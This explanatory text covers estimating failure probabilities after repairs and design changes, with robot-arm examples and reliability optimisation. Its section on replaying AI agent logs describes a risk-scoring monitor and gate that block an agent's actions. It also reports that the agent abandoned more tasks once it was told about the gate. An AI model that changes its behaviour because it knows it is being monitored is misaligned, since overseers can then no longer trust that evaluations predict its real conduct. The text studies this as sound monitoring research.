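Repairs can introduce new failures. Suppose engineers fix every failure above 3, but the new software fails below −3. A tester who reuses the proposal centred at 3 will almost never sample below −3, so 1,000 tests will almost certainly all pass, although the failure probability is still 0.00135. The old proposal is good for checking the repair but not for finding new failures elsewhere.

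Sinha and colleagues make the same point about importance sampling that relies heavily on known failure modes. One of their baselines chose driving segments using a difficulty score learned from simulations of earlier versions of the planner. It found 5.1% of the failing segments, hardly more than random sampling did. The score measured a segment's general difficulty, which was of little use for predicting where this particular planner would fail.

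Some of the old evidence is still useful after a repair. The operating distribution usually stays the same, since it describes the operators and not the arm, though people may move faster around an arm they trust more. The old failures are also good regression tests for checking that the faults are gone. But even if the repaired arm passes all 500 of them, the tester can't calculate a new failure probability from the results, because the 500 cases aren't a sample of ordinary use.

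Old runs remain valid if the change would have made no difference to them. Suppose the repair slows the arm only when the camera measures an operator speed above 1.6 m/s. If the recording of an old run shows that the measured speed never went above that, the new software would have given the same result. The tester can concentrate new runs on speeds above 1.6 m/s, which make up 2.3% of movements. If 1,000 random runs from that range all pass, the 95% upper limit on the range's contribution to the failure probability is 0.003 × 0.023, or about 0.00007. The estimate for lower speeds still has to come from the old runs.

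### Replaying the logs of an AI agent

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, apply this reasoning to AI agents that use tools. In their main example, a second model gives each of the agent's actions a risk score, and a gate decides whether to allow the action. The old gate allows everything. To predict the effect of a stricter gate, they replay each logged task until the two gates would first act differently:

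- If they never differ, the logged outcome still applies.
- If the new gate would end the task, the developer uses the harm logged up to that point and a stated rule for how to count a stopped task.
- If the new gate would refuse the action but let the agent try something else, the log can't show what happens next. The developer has to run the agent again from that point or accept a range of possible outcomes.

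For example, suppose a task has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate that ends the task at any score above 0.94 would end it before the third action. If the log records only that the task caused harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came before the third action or whether the gate would have prevented it. In one experiment, leaving out the timing of harm raised the upper limit on the probability of harm from 6.4% to 15.9%.

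The team tested two gates that let the agent try again, using a log of 7,200 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They reran only the tasks that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the sandbox:

| | Harm according to the log alone | Harm after the reruns | Harm in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

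The rule was to approve a gate only if the agent caused harm in at most 25% of tasks and completed at least 37%, with 95% confidence in each limit. The log alone didn't provide enough evidence to decide on either gate. With the reruns, the rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, as it did in the live tests. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably, not counting the calls used to produce the original log.

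The reruns slightly underestimated harm for both gates. A restored sandbox may not match the original exactly, and more reruns don't remove the resulting error. If 10% of tasks need a rerun and the estimated chance of harm on those tasks is off by up to 5 percentage points, the overall estimate can be off by up to 0.5 points. Testers then can't reliably certify a gate whose true harm rate is within 0.5 points of the limit, however many reruns they do.

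Replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the new gate in advance. When the team mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on more tasks than replay had predicted. Replacing the model made the old log useless for replay, because the new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks.

Harm was far more common in these experiments than failures were in the earlier examples. When failures are as rare as in those examples, a log has the same limits as any other set of random runs.

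### Choosing a design with a lower failure probability

Some changes affect only how often each configuration occurs. If floor markings slow operators by 0.15 m/s on average and the arm stays the same, reweighting the old runs gives the new failure probability, 0.00023. *A Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithm for Reliability-Based Optimization* (2015) compares similar designs by estimating the failure probability of one, then reweighting the same samples to get the failure probabilities of the others.

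In *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) look for the design with the lowest failure probability. They consider products that vary slightly in manufacture, such as memory cells in a chip, each of which may need a failure probability as low as one in 100 million. They use a Gaussian process to predict how each variation performs, then estimate each design's failure probability by importance sampling on these predictions. Their main criterion for choosing the next test, knowledge gradient, selects the one expected to lead to the most reliable final design.

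This criterion concentrates tests on the part of the failure boundary near promising designs, whereas an older method spreads them along the whole boundary. The best version of knowledge gradient came first or tied for first on 10 of 12 artificial problems with 2 to 16 variables. On a graphics processor, it took up to 40 seconds to choose a test.

Buckingham and colleagues could check each chosen design with about a million samples of the true function, because their test problems were quick to evaluate. If the system were slow or expensive to run, the tester would have only the surrogate's estimate of the chosen design's failure probability. That estimate is probably too low, because the search picks the design with the lowest estimate, which may be low only because the surrogate has missed some of the design's failures. The tester therefore needs new runs of the chosen design before entering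 its failure probability in a risk model.
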